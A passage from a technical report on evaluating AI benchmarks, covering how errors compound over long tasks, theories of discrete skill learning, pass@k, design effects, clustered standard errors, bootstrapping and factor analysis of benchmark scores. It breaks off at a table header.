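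The formula also shows that tasks of different lengths have different thresholds. A system reaches 50% on a long task of N steps when its error rate per step is about 0.69/N, so a task ten times as long requires an error rate ten times lower. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, tasks of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps have roughly evenly spaced thresholds, as in Suite A. A suite whose tasks all take about 20 steps is more like one of the clusters in Suite B.

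*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence assumption directly. It gave 19 models web-service tasks, such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request, both as single subtasks and in chains of up to 20. If the subtasks were independent, the success rate on a chain would be the product of the success rates on its subtasks. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41%, but the models achieved 74%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single subtasks, which implies about 35% for a chain of 20, but it succeeded in 73% of runs.

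Part of the gap probably comes from the grader, which checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on. Wan and colleagues also think that competence is correlated within a run, so that a model that gets the start of a chain right tends to get the rest right. Such correlation raises the success rate above the formula's prediction. Suppose that in half of all runs a model gets every step right, and in the other half it gets each step right 90% of the time. It averages 95% per step, so the formula predicts a 36% success rate for 20 steps. The actual rate is 56%, the average of 100% and 12%.

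The failures were also concentrated. Wan and colleagues set aside chains from two of the simulated environments, where no model had passed many of the tasks. Among the remaining chains of 20 subtasks, 219 runs failed. In 169 of these, the model did all the work correctly but reported the answer incorrectly, and 167 of those 169 came from two of the remaining environments. This looks much more like a shared obstacle than a small risk of failure at each of the 20 subtasks adding up.

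Extrapolating from a single step can also be too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model that answered without reasoning first, got the first step right almost every time, yet its chance of an error-free run dropped below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy fell partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which the team showed by planting errors in the record. Larger models were also affected by their earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^N as only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and because dependence between steps can push the actual success rate well above or below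 it.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a continuous version of the formula, suggesting that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. He abandoned the idea in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every agent's failure rate declined over the course of a task. The two assumptions give very different success rates away from the 50% point. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at 6% of four-hour tasks under a constant failure rate, and at about 20% with the typical decline that Hamilton found. On 15-minute tasks, its success rate would be 84% under a constant failure rate and 74% with the decline.

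The average failure rate across a suite can decline over time even if the failure rate on each task is constant. If an agent is well suited to some tasks and badly suited to others, it will fail early on the tasks that suit it badly, and the ones it is still working on after an hour will mostly be those that suit it well. A declining failure rate therefore doesn't have to mean that agents grow more reliable as they work.

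### Skills learned in discrete units

The threshold derivation leaves open why the loss curve is so smooth if skills arrive suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of indivisible skills, or quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful skills first, and the frequency with which text calls for the skills follows a power law. The share of predictions that need the j-th skill is then

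pⱼ ∝ j^−(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n skills pays extra loss on every prediction that needs a later one. If the extra loss is the same each time, summing over the missing skills gives

L − L∞ ∝ Σ pⱼ (for j > n) ∝ n^−α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model learns is proportional to its size, and its excess loss falls as a power of its size. This power law is smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

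This is the threshold derivation with a particular distribution of thresholds. The j-th skill has weight pⱼ and a threshold at a model size proportional to j. Each time model size grows tenfold, the total weight of the skills with thresholds still above it shrinks by the same factor, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. Training text has this regular spread of thresholds because it contains an enormous number of skills, from very common to very rare, but a suite of 200 tasks may not have it.

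Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 artificial puzzles, each of which asked a network whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law. The loss on individual puzzles dropped suddenly at different scales, while the average loss fell roughly as a power law. The team also tracked the loss on individual tokens of real text in the Pythia models, an open series, at sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it fell at several.

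That result conflicts with the simplest version of the theory, which assumes that each prediction depends on only one skill. The assumption lets Michaud and colleagues add up the losses skill by skill. When a prediction needs several skills, learning one of them may help a little or not at all, so the total loss is no longer a simple sum over skills.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) extended the theory to skills that build on one another. They began with 64 separate puzzles, where the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on the median puzzle. They then built 32 puzzles that each combined a private part with a part common to all 32. When the network learned the private part of one of these puzzles, its loss on that puzzle fell to a plateau of half a bit, where it answered half of the inputs correctly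 and did no better than chance on the rest. The loss fell to near zero when the network learned the common part.

In a suite built like this, progress on many tasks could plateau until the model learns a part they all share. It would then start solving them at about the same time, much like the second half of Suite B. The plateau would be visible only with a continuous score.

Thresholds also depend on the training data. In the theory of Minniti and colleagues, a network learns a skill sooner if more examples require it and if the skills the network already has make it easier to learn. When they made the advanced puzzles five times as frequent as the basic ones, the network learned most of the advanced ones first, without building on the basic ones. A developer can therefore rearrange the thresholds in a suite by changing the mix of training data.

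The evidence so far on how much this happens in practice is fairly encouraging for forecasters. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked how open models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters performed on 91 tasks during training. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others combined simple tasks, such as making that change and then capitalising the result. Tasks reached a fixed accuracy in a similar order across models, with an average correlation of 0.81, even between models from different developers. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task reached that accuracy no earlier than its components. But a forecast needs the distances between thresholds as well as their order, and these tasks were far simpler than those in a modern suite.

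Other theories change how one skill leads to the next. In the "domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network learns skills one after another at a steady rate, so loss falls with the same exponent in training steps as in parameters. The quanta model predicts a smaller exponent for steps, and the paper finds that published results fit the domino prediction better. The difference would be slight for the Pythia models, whose measured exponent of 0.083 for parameters implies 0.077 for steps under the quanta model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adapts the quanta model to training that repeats the same data, reasoning that repetition doesn't supply new rare skills. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a model can't acquire an advanced skill until it has learned all the prerequisites, so one missing prerequisite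 can prevent it from learning many other skills.

### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask what falling loss implies about tasks that combine several skills. They treat language as a collection of short texts. Understanding each text takes a certain number of skills, which are drawn independently at random from a long list. Larger models misunderstand a smaller share of the texts. Because the skills are mixed at random, a small set of misunderstood texts can't contain a large share of the texts for many different skills. A low overall error rate therefore guarantees competence in most individual skills.

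To extend this to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the texts two at a time and count a joined text as misunderstood if the model fails on either half. Joining at most doubles the error rate, so if a larger model has half the smaller model's error rate on single texts, its error rate on joined texts is no higher than the smaller model's on single texts. The theorem then gives the larger model the same guarantee on pairs of skills that it gave the smaller model on single skills.

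Under the scaling law they use, halving the error takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, or roughly a hundred times the compute. A second hundredfold increase extends the guarantee from pairs of skills to groups of four. These guarantees are lower bounds on performance, so the real gaps in compute could be smaller. If the bounds were tight, a suite with equal numbers of tasks needing one, two, four and eight skills would have thresholds evenly spaced on a log scale of compute, while a suite of only four-skill tasks would have its thresholds clustered together.

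The theory allows any correlation among the model's errors, but it requires skills to be drawn independently. In real text, some combinations of skills are common and others almost never occur. If two skills rarely appear together in the training text, a model could fail at every task that combines them with almost no effect on its loss. Scores on a suite built from unusual combinations, which designers like because models can't have memorised the answers, could then stay near zero while loss kept falling.

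*Skill-Mix* (2023) turned the prediction into an evaluation in which models must combine several language skills at once. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports on models that had mastered each skill in a pair separately. When a task required both skills in one call to the model, average success rates were between 0.9% and 7.6%. With two calls, they were between 88% and 100%. Multiplying the success rates for the single skills would have given far too high a forecast for one call.

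The models did combine the new skills well with operations they had practised alongside those skills in training, with a median success rate of 100%. This fits the idea that skills combine if training has mixed them, but it doesn't prove it, because the familiar operations were also of a different kind.

### Repeated attempts and the hardest tasks

A suite's score also rises if systems get more attempts at each task. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in a given number of attempts, written here as m. If a system has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^m, which falls exponentially as m grows. With p = 0.1, it is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100.

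Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that the failure rate on whole suites falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. (Strictly, they plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly equal to the failure rate when failures are rare.) Schaeffer and colleagues resolve the puzzle by averaging over tasks. If f(p) is now the density of single-attempt success rates in the suite, the share of tasks solved within m attempts is

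pass(m) = 1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^m f(p) dp

If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is 1/(m + 1), so the failure rate is about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The easy tasks are soon solved, leaving those with very small success rates. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the failure rate falls as m^−b if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A smaller b means more tasks that are nearly impossible and slower progress.

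They checked this on 128 mathematics problems with the Pythia models, and on 159 harmful requests that attackers repeatedly tried to get several leading models to answer. With more attempts, failure rates on single items fell exponentially, while the averages generally followed power laws. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers eventually succeeded with every request. Without a tail of very hard requests, their average success rate rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers create the tail by deliberately including tasks of varying difficulty, in which case this law too comes partly from the choice of tasks.

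The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, but they aren't when an agent can learn from its earlier attempts. In an EdgeBench experiment on 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 36.1 when only the best of six separate two-hour attempts counted, and 43.0 when it worked for 12 hours without a break and kept its notes and results.

The formula gives the right average even if the tasks aren't independent, but a reliable estimate of the exponent b does require independence, because b depends on the few hardest tasks. If those are variants of one problem, the estimate reflects a single weakness of the model.

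Later work has tried to forecast success at large numbers of attempts from results at small numbers. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by assuming that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show how much such forecasts depend on that assumption. They prove that results from a fixed number of attempts per task generally can't determine the success rate for any larger number, however many tasks of the same kind the evaluator adds. For 64 attempts, they construct two suites that would produce identical results, even though the failure rate keeps falling as a power law in one and eventually falls exponentially in the other.

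The ambiguity can be very large on real data. Singh and Singh used records of 10,000 attempts per task in four combinations of model and benchmark, and asked what an evaluator could have concluded from 16 attempts per task, even with unlimited tasks. The highest failure rate at 1,000 attempts consistent with the results was 1.5 times the lowest in the best case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts per task, the results determined the failure rate almost exactly for one model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Nearly all the failures remaining at 1,000 attempts came from a single problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time.

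## Counting the independent tasks in a suite

If a system solves half of 200 independent tasks, its score has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. This is the typical gap between its scores on this suite and on the much larger pool of tasks the suite is meant to represent. The error is larger when the tasks come in families, because a system that fails one task in a family will often fail the others. Survey statisticians had the same problem when they interviewed several people in each neighbourhood, and their solution also works for task suites.

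### The design effect

The calculation starts from the intraclass correlation, r, which measures how alike the tasks in a family are. It is the share of the variation in one system's results that lies between families rather than within them:

r = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

At r = 0, the system's result on one task gives no information about the other tasks in its family. At r = 1, the system passes either every task in a family or none. If it passes 85% of the tasks in half of the families and 15% in the other half, r is about 0.5, and two tasks from one family have the same outcome about three times in four.

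To estimate r for families of m tasks, let B be m times the variance of the family averages, and W the average variance within families. Then r ≈ (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W).

Each task adds its own variance to the family's total, plus a covariance with each of the other m − 1 tasks. The variance of the suite's score is therefore larger than it would be for independent tasks by a factor called the design effect:

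design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective number of tasks is the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision as the suite. It equals the actual number of tasks divided by the design effect. For 200 tasks in 20 families of 10 with r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective number is about 36. The table shows the effect of doubling the number of tasks in two different ways.

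| Suite (r = 0.5 within families) | Tasks | Design effect | Effective number | Standard error at a 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unrelated tasks | 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 20 families of 10 | 200 | 5.5 | 36 | 8.3 points |
| 20 families of 20 | 400 | 10.5 | 38 | 8.1 points |
| 40 families of 10 | 400 | 5.5 | 73 | 5.9 points |

Doubling the size of every family adds 200 tasks but only about as much information as two independent tasks would. A family of any size counts for at most 1/r independent tasks, so 20 families with r = 0.5 count for at most 40. The same limit applies to repeated runs of one task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when models rated each item in one dataset ten times, the ten ratings held as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

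When families differ in size, people often put the average size into the formula, which overstates the number of independent tasks. The correct m is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of tasks. If ten families have one task each and ten have 19 each, the average is still 10, but the correct m is 18.1. The design effect rises from 5.5 to about 9.6, and the 200 tasks count as about 21 independent tasks.

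Measured values of r cover nearly the whole range. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has roughly 5,000 questions, many of them variants built on the same rules. Across 30 models r averaged 0.90, so the questions count as about 130 independent ones. At a score of 75%, the 95% interval grows from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, and the benchmark can't separate its three leading models. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), r averaged zero across 13 models, even though its 84 programming tasks share only 11 game worlds and tasks in the same world use the same scripts. A forecaster has to measure r, since shared material alone doesn't show that results on those tasks are correlated.

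All this assumes that the families are a sample from something larger. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, makes the correction depend on whether the results will be applied beyond the groups in the data. A forecaster has to account for which families the designers happened to pick when drawing conclusions about software engineering in general, but not when only predicting scores on these same 200 tasks.

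### Clustered standard errors

The design effect treats every family as equally correlated. A clustered standard error avoids that assumption by working directly from the results. Let sᵢ be the score on task i, s̄ the suite's average and n the number of tasks:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ over families ( Σ over tasks in the family (sᵢ − s̄) )² )

For each family, the formula adds up how far the tasks lie above or below the average, then squares the total. Unrelated deviations within a family mostly cancel, but deviations in the same direction accumulate and make the squared total large.

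In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) brought this method from the social sciences to language models and tried it on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. In DROP and RACE-H, a family is a set of questions about one passage of text. In MGSM, it is one school mathematics problem in ten languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the inflation.

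| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but nearly three times the effective number of independent questions. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow.

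Later work supports the correction but finds it too small when there are few families. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with known true scores and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. Intervals from clustered standard errors, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies when samples are large, contained it too rarely on small benchmarks. The only method that worked at every size they tried was a Bayesian model in which each family has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the system's overall rate.

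That comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian model, because the simulation drew its data from the same distributions the model assumed. When the team used other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the standard ones. The simulated families were tightly correlated, often with r near 0.5, so the failure is relevant to suites like the one in the example.

Anglin tested a simpler repair that bases the interval on the number of families as well as the effective number of tasks. With 20 families, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.09. In the worked example, this widens the interval from ±16.2 points to ±17.4, compared with ±6.9 from the ordinary calculation. In simulations with 20 groups of about 30 items and r near 0.1, the adjustment raised the share of intervals containing the true value from 93.0% to 94.7%.

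Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates one shared amount of variation between families. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing the mixed-effects standard error with Miller's. If the two disagree, some families are probably much more tightly correlated than others, and a single r describes the suite badly.

### Resampling families, tasks and runs

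Miller's formula gives the error of an average. A forecaster usually needs the error of something more complicated, such as the slope of a fitted law or the date at which it crosses 80%. The bootstrap handles these by building many imitation suites from the real one and repeating the whole analysis on each:

1. Draw as many families as the suite has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
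2. Within each drawn family, draw its tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw its runs with replacement.
4. Recompute the scores, refit the law and record the result.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of results.

METR uses this three-level version for its time horizons. The order matters because most of the uncertainty usually comes from the top level. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the variance for data with three levels. For F families of m tasks with n runs each, it is

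Var = V_family / F + V_task / (Fm) + V_run / (Fmn)

In the worked example, the total variance of one result is 0.25, half of it between families. Suppose differences between tasks account for 0.075 of the rest and differences between runs for 0.05. The standard error is then 8.3 points with one run per task and 8.2 with eight. A bootstrap that treated all 1,600 runs as independent would give a standard error of about 1.3 points. Extra runs help far more when the tasks are independent. In Miller's example, with independent questions whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, six runs per question cut the variance by more than half.

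Some analysts skip the second and third steps and keep each drawn family whole. In Anglin's simulations with 20 groups of about 30 items, the intervals from this shortcut contained the true value 91.7% of the time, against 94.7% for a bootstrap that also resampled within groups. With only about three items per group, the fuller bootstrap's intervals tended to be slightly too wide. Both versions included an invented group with one pass and one failure, because an ordinary bootstrap does badly when scores are close to 100%.

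*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a bootstrap for agents that operate ordinary software. It resamples scenarios, settings and runs within each application but keeps the applications fixed. The resulting interval is right for those applications but too narrow for generalising to others.

Analysts don't always know which tasks belong to the same family. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which scores models on predictions about videos, repeated the bootstrap with groups of different sizes. Grouping by video captured nearly all of the dependence, and coarser groups only widened the intervals. A forecaster can do the same by grouping tasks by template, then by source, then by skill. If the standard error keeps growing substantially as the groups get coarser, the narrower families are probably still related to one another. But the bootstrap becomes unreliable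 with very few groups, so a change at the coarsest level is weak evidence.

### The number of dimensions is a different count

Researchers also publish a number called the effective dimensionality of a suite, which is easy to mistake for the effective number of tasks. They take a table of many systems' scores on k tests, compute the correlation between every pair of tests, and find the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one independent direction. The count is

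D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) notes that D ranges from 1, when all the tests are perfectly correlated, to k, when they are uncorrelated. For forty tests that all correlate at 0.68, the correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 27.52 and 39 of 0.32. The eigenvalues sum to 40 and their squares sum to about 761, so D = 40² / 761, or about 2.1.

A forecaster who used this number for error bars would treat the forty tests as two independent ones. That can be badly wrong, because the correlations include the tests' shared rise with scale. For example, forty tests might measure unrelated skills, with 68% of the variation in each test across the systems in the table coming from scale and the rest from noise specific to that test. Every pair would then correlate at 0.68, and D would be 2.1. But once the forecaster had fitted the effect of scale, the remaining errors would be independent,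 so averaging the forty tests would divide the variance of the error around the trend by forty.

The intraclass correlation avoids this problem because it compares tasks within one system's results, where scale doesn't vary. D also changes with the choice of systems. If every pair of Kearns's 19 tasks had the average correlation, removing the effect of parameter count would raise D from 2.3 to 3.7.

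Sha and Zhao (2026) found the same sensitivity on a larger scale in *BenchScope*. The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, have a D of 1.7 across 4,576 models. When they sorted the models by overall score and calculated D for 500 at a time, it was 2.65 among the weakest, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle and rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

The number of systems also limits D. If passes and failures were purely random, T tasks and N systems would give a D of about TN / (T + N). For the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 134 agents, D would be about 106, even though all 500 tasks would be independent. The observed value is 7.9. Noise can also inflate D. BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, has a D of 29, but only eight or nine of its dimensions can be distinguished from chance. Sha and Zhao recommend D as a quick check for redundancy,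 and it works well for that. D describes how many ways systems differ, which helps in finding the skills behind the scores, but it doesn't measure how precise an average score is.

### What cancels when two systems take the same tasks

Suppose the designers of the example suite happened to pick easy families. Every system's score is then too high, but the difference between two systems may be about right. If A and B have standard errors SE_A and SE_B, and their errors have a correlation c, the error of the difference is

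SE_difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2c · SE_A · SE_B )

If two systems' scores each have an error of 8.3 points, the difference between the scores has an error of 11.7 points if the systems took separate suites (c = 0), or 3.7 points if they took the same suite and c = 0.9. For related tasks, the analyst should compute the difference between the systems on each task and apply the clustered formula to those differences.

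Miller calls the gain from such pairing "free", but understates it in one example. For two systems with evenly spread scores that correlate at 0.5, Miller puts the reduction in variance at a third, but the paper's own figures give a half. The same error inflates the estimate of how many independent questions a benchmark needs to detect a three-point difference reliably, which in this example should be about 727 instead of about 969.

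Applying the design effect to a comparison can adjust its precision in the wrong direction. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers by giving 120 prompts to four models five times each. For most purposes these count as only 407 independent answers, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. But every model answered every prompt, so that resemblance makes a comparison between models more precise.

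The cancellation fails when a family favours one system over another. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how strongly the differences between closely ranked models clustered by subject on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subjects. The median design effect over nine pairs was 1.88, but for two pairs it was 6.7 and 31.5, because one model's advantage was concentrated in particular subjects. In the worst case, about 12,000 questions gave no more information than 400 independent ones would. The intraclass correlation for that pair was only 0.036, but it had a large effect because each subject had about 860 questions. The figure of 31.5 is rough, because 14 subjects are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

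*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 22 agent benchmarks to distinguish tasks that are equally hard for all models from tasks that suit some models better than others. Only the second kind affects a ranking of the models. The same is true of scaffolds, the software through which a model uses tools and takes actions. Where few scaffolds had been tried, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have improved the reliability of a model ranking by no more than about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

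A suite usually determines a scaling law's slope better than its level. Suppose a suite's score climbs by ten points for each tenfold increase in compute, and that luck in the choice of task families has raised every score by 8.3 points. The fitted slope is still ten points, but the law underestimates the compute needed to reach any given score by a factor of about seven. Testing more systems on the same suite won't reveal the error, since they all share it.

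Giving two systems the same suite cancels less of the error in their difference when their scores are far apart. Suppose a suite has 20 families, each of which a system either solves completely or fails completely, and the order of difficulty is the same for every system. Two systems with true scores of 45% and 55% differ only on the families whose thresholds lie between them. The standard error of their difference is 6.7 points, against 15.7 if they had taken separate suites. For systems at 25% and 75%, it is 11.2 points against 13.7. The slope is still better determined in this second case, because an error of 11 points in a difference of 50 is proportionally smaller than an error of 7 in 10. Less error cancels because the weaker system's score depends mostly on the easy families and the stronger system's on the hard ones, and the suite may represent one group well and the other badly.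 METR's change of suite also changed its estimated doubling time, which would not have happened if the error were the same for all systems.

The bootstrap accounts for this cancellation if the analyst scores every system on the same resampled suite before refitting the law. Drawing separate task families for each system would remove the cancellation and make the slope look less certain than it is.

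### Signs of hidden duplication

The calculations above require a list of families, and designers' categories are an unreliable source. Sha and Zhao found that 20 categories in a benchmark of function calling (getting a model to use software tools) behave like seven groups. The categories for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript correlate at up to 0.84. The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro have an average correlation of 0.95. Tasks that share a label may also be little more alike than tasks that don't. A hundred BigCodeBench tasks that all use one programming library have a D of about 18, compared with about 19 for a hundred drawn from seven libraries.

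The simplest sign of duplication is similar wording. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures both the similarity in wording and the similarity in model performance for every pair of questions in a benchmark. Comparing performance can catch questions that look different but require the same skill. For forecasting, this comparison should adjust for each model's overall ability, because otherwise two unrelated tasks of similar difficulty will also look alike.

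Whole benchmarks can duplicate one another. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025) scores each benchmark by the average correlation between its ranking of models and the rankings from other benchmarks in its field. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the rankings from MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard correlate at 0.96, and the correlation is between 0.88 and 0.97 within each of seven subgroups of models. Some of these subgroups contain only models of similar size, so the tendency of both scores to rise with scale probably doesn't fully explain the correlation. Dropping MMLU-Pro changes the leaderboard's D by less than 0.02.

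In a more extreme case, benchmarks rank models identically. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 benchmarks with models' progress on long tasks. For the five models it tested on optimisation problems, NL2Repo (building software repositories), SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) and Claw Eval (carrying out tasks as an agent) gave the same ranking. APEX Agents and CyberGym shared another. If the first three benchmarks all correlate with some outcome, that is one finding rather than three, and the paper warns that "the benchmark count is not an independent-sample count".

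However, identical rankings of five models can't prove that two benchmarks are duplicates. Five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, so 29 unrelated benchmarks would be expected to produce about three identical pairs by chance, and many more if scores on all of them rose with scale. It takes more models, preferably of similar overall ability, to tell whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. Until then, the cautious choice is to put them in one family when computing error bars. When Zheng and colleagues summarise models' abilities, they similarly divide each benchmark's weight by the square root of the number of related versions, so that three variants of SWE-bench don't count three times.

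## Finding out what the tasks have in common

Comparing benchmarks in pairs can expose duplicates, but it doesn't show how many distinct skills account for a table of scores. Researchers look for these skills using principal component analysis and factor analysis, methods psychologists have long used on human intelligence tests. When applied to AI systems' scores, both usually find one dimension that explains much of the variation. A forecaster needs to know whether this dimension reflects a shared skill or only that newer and larger systems are better at everything.

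### Components and factors

Both methods start from a table with a row for each system and a column for each test. The analyst usually rescales the columns to the same average and spread, so that no test dominates just because its scores vary more.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from system to system. This is the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the total variance is

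share = r + (1 − r) / k

If twelve tests have an average correlation of 0.73, one component explains 75% of their variance, compared with 8% if the tests are unrelated. The 75% figure is therefore mostly a restatement of the average correlation, and anything that inflates the correlations will inflate it too.

Factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from. With a single factor, the rescaled score of system s on test i is

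zᵢₛ = λᵢ gₛ + eᵢₛ

Here g is the system's unobserved general ability, λ is the test's loading (how strongly scores on it depend on that ability), and e is everything specific to the test, such as odd formatting. Under this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at 0.90, they share something beyond general ability, and the analyst adds another factor.

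PCA has no term for e, the part of a score that shared abilities don't explain. As Kearns points out, it treats all variance as shared, so variance specific to a single test affects the estimates of ability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) prefers factor analysis for the same reason.

With several factors, the analyst can rotate the axes without changing the fit, so the data don't determine which way the axes should point. One popular rotation forces the factors to be uncorrelated. *One Capability or Many?* warns that this spreads a strong general factor over several axes, so that none of them looks dominant. If the analyst lets the factors correlate, the general ability shows up in the correlations between them. So "one general factor" and "three correlated factors" can describe nearly the same table.

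### Choices that affect the result

The analyst first has to decide which systems count as different. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 open models, many of them slight variations on one another. They removed near-duplicates by comparing scores and then names, which left 591 models. The results were much the same in two larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models.

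The next choice is whether to analyse raw percentages or convert them to log-odds, which straightens S-curves. This choice can greatly change the factors found. When Kearns fitted five factors to raw scores on his 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. After he converted the scores to log-odds and corrected for guessing, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

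Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for model size. His figures don't quite support this, because the factor had split up before he added parameter count to the analysis. Adding it changed the shares only to 41%, 36% and 14%. The three factors also start to rise at successively larger model sizes, so they may partly separate easy tasks from hard ones rather than one skill from another.

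Most tables also have gaps, since nobody runs every system on every test. An analyst can drop the incomplete rows or fill the gaps with estimates from similar systems. Filling the gaps probably makes the scores look more orderly than they are.

Finally, the analyst must decide how many factors to keep. The usual method is parallel analysis, which generates random tables of the same size and keeps a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in, say, 95% of them. This guards against mistaking noise for a pattern, but Ilić and Gignac note that it gives the wrong number in about a quarter of cases. In their data it gave one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly.

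### One factor, two or three

Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four abilities, based on theories of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. That model failed, and they accepted one with a general factor behind all twelve tests and a weaker factor for reading and knowledge combined. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. They attribute the higher figure partly to the length of the AI tests, since longer tests contain less noise, but the six shortest still had an average correlation of 0.63. Another likely reason is that the AI models ranged from about 100 million parameters to more than 200 billion.

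Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in scores from HELM, a large collection of language tasks, and named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) and negatively with language modelling (−0.50), so a change in training methods can move two abilities in opposite directions.

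The fit was poor, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, though a second method gave similar factors. The reasoning factor depends mostly on two versions of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which scored 3.1 and 3.6 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two account for more than three quarters of the variation in that factor, so it might be better described as the difference between OpenAI's best models of 2022 and everyone else's.

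Other papers report something closer to a single dimension. One factor was enough in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The first component explained 79.4% of the variance in *One Capability or Many?* and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), where parallel analysis supported keeping up to three components.

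Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a dominant component and a smaller one that is borderline by parallel analysis. The smaller one gives positive weight to tests of working as an agent on a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five systems that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

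| Source | Systems | Tests | Result |
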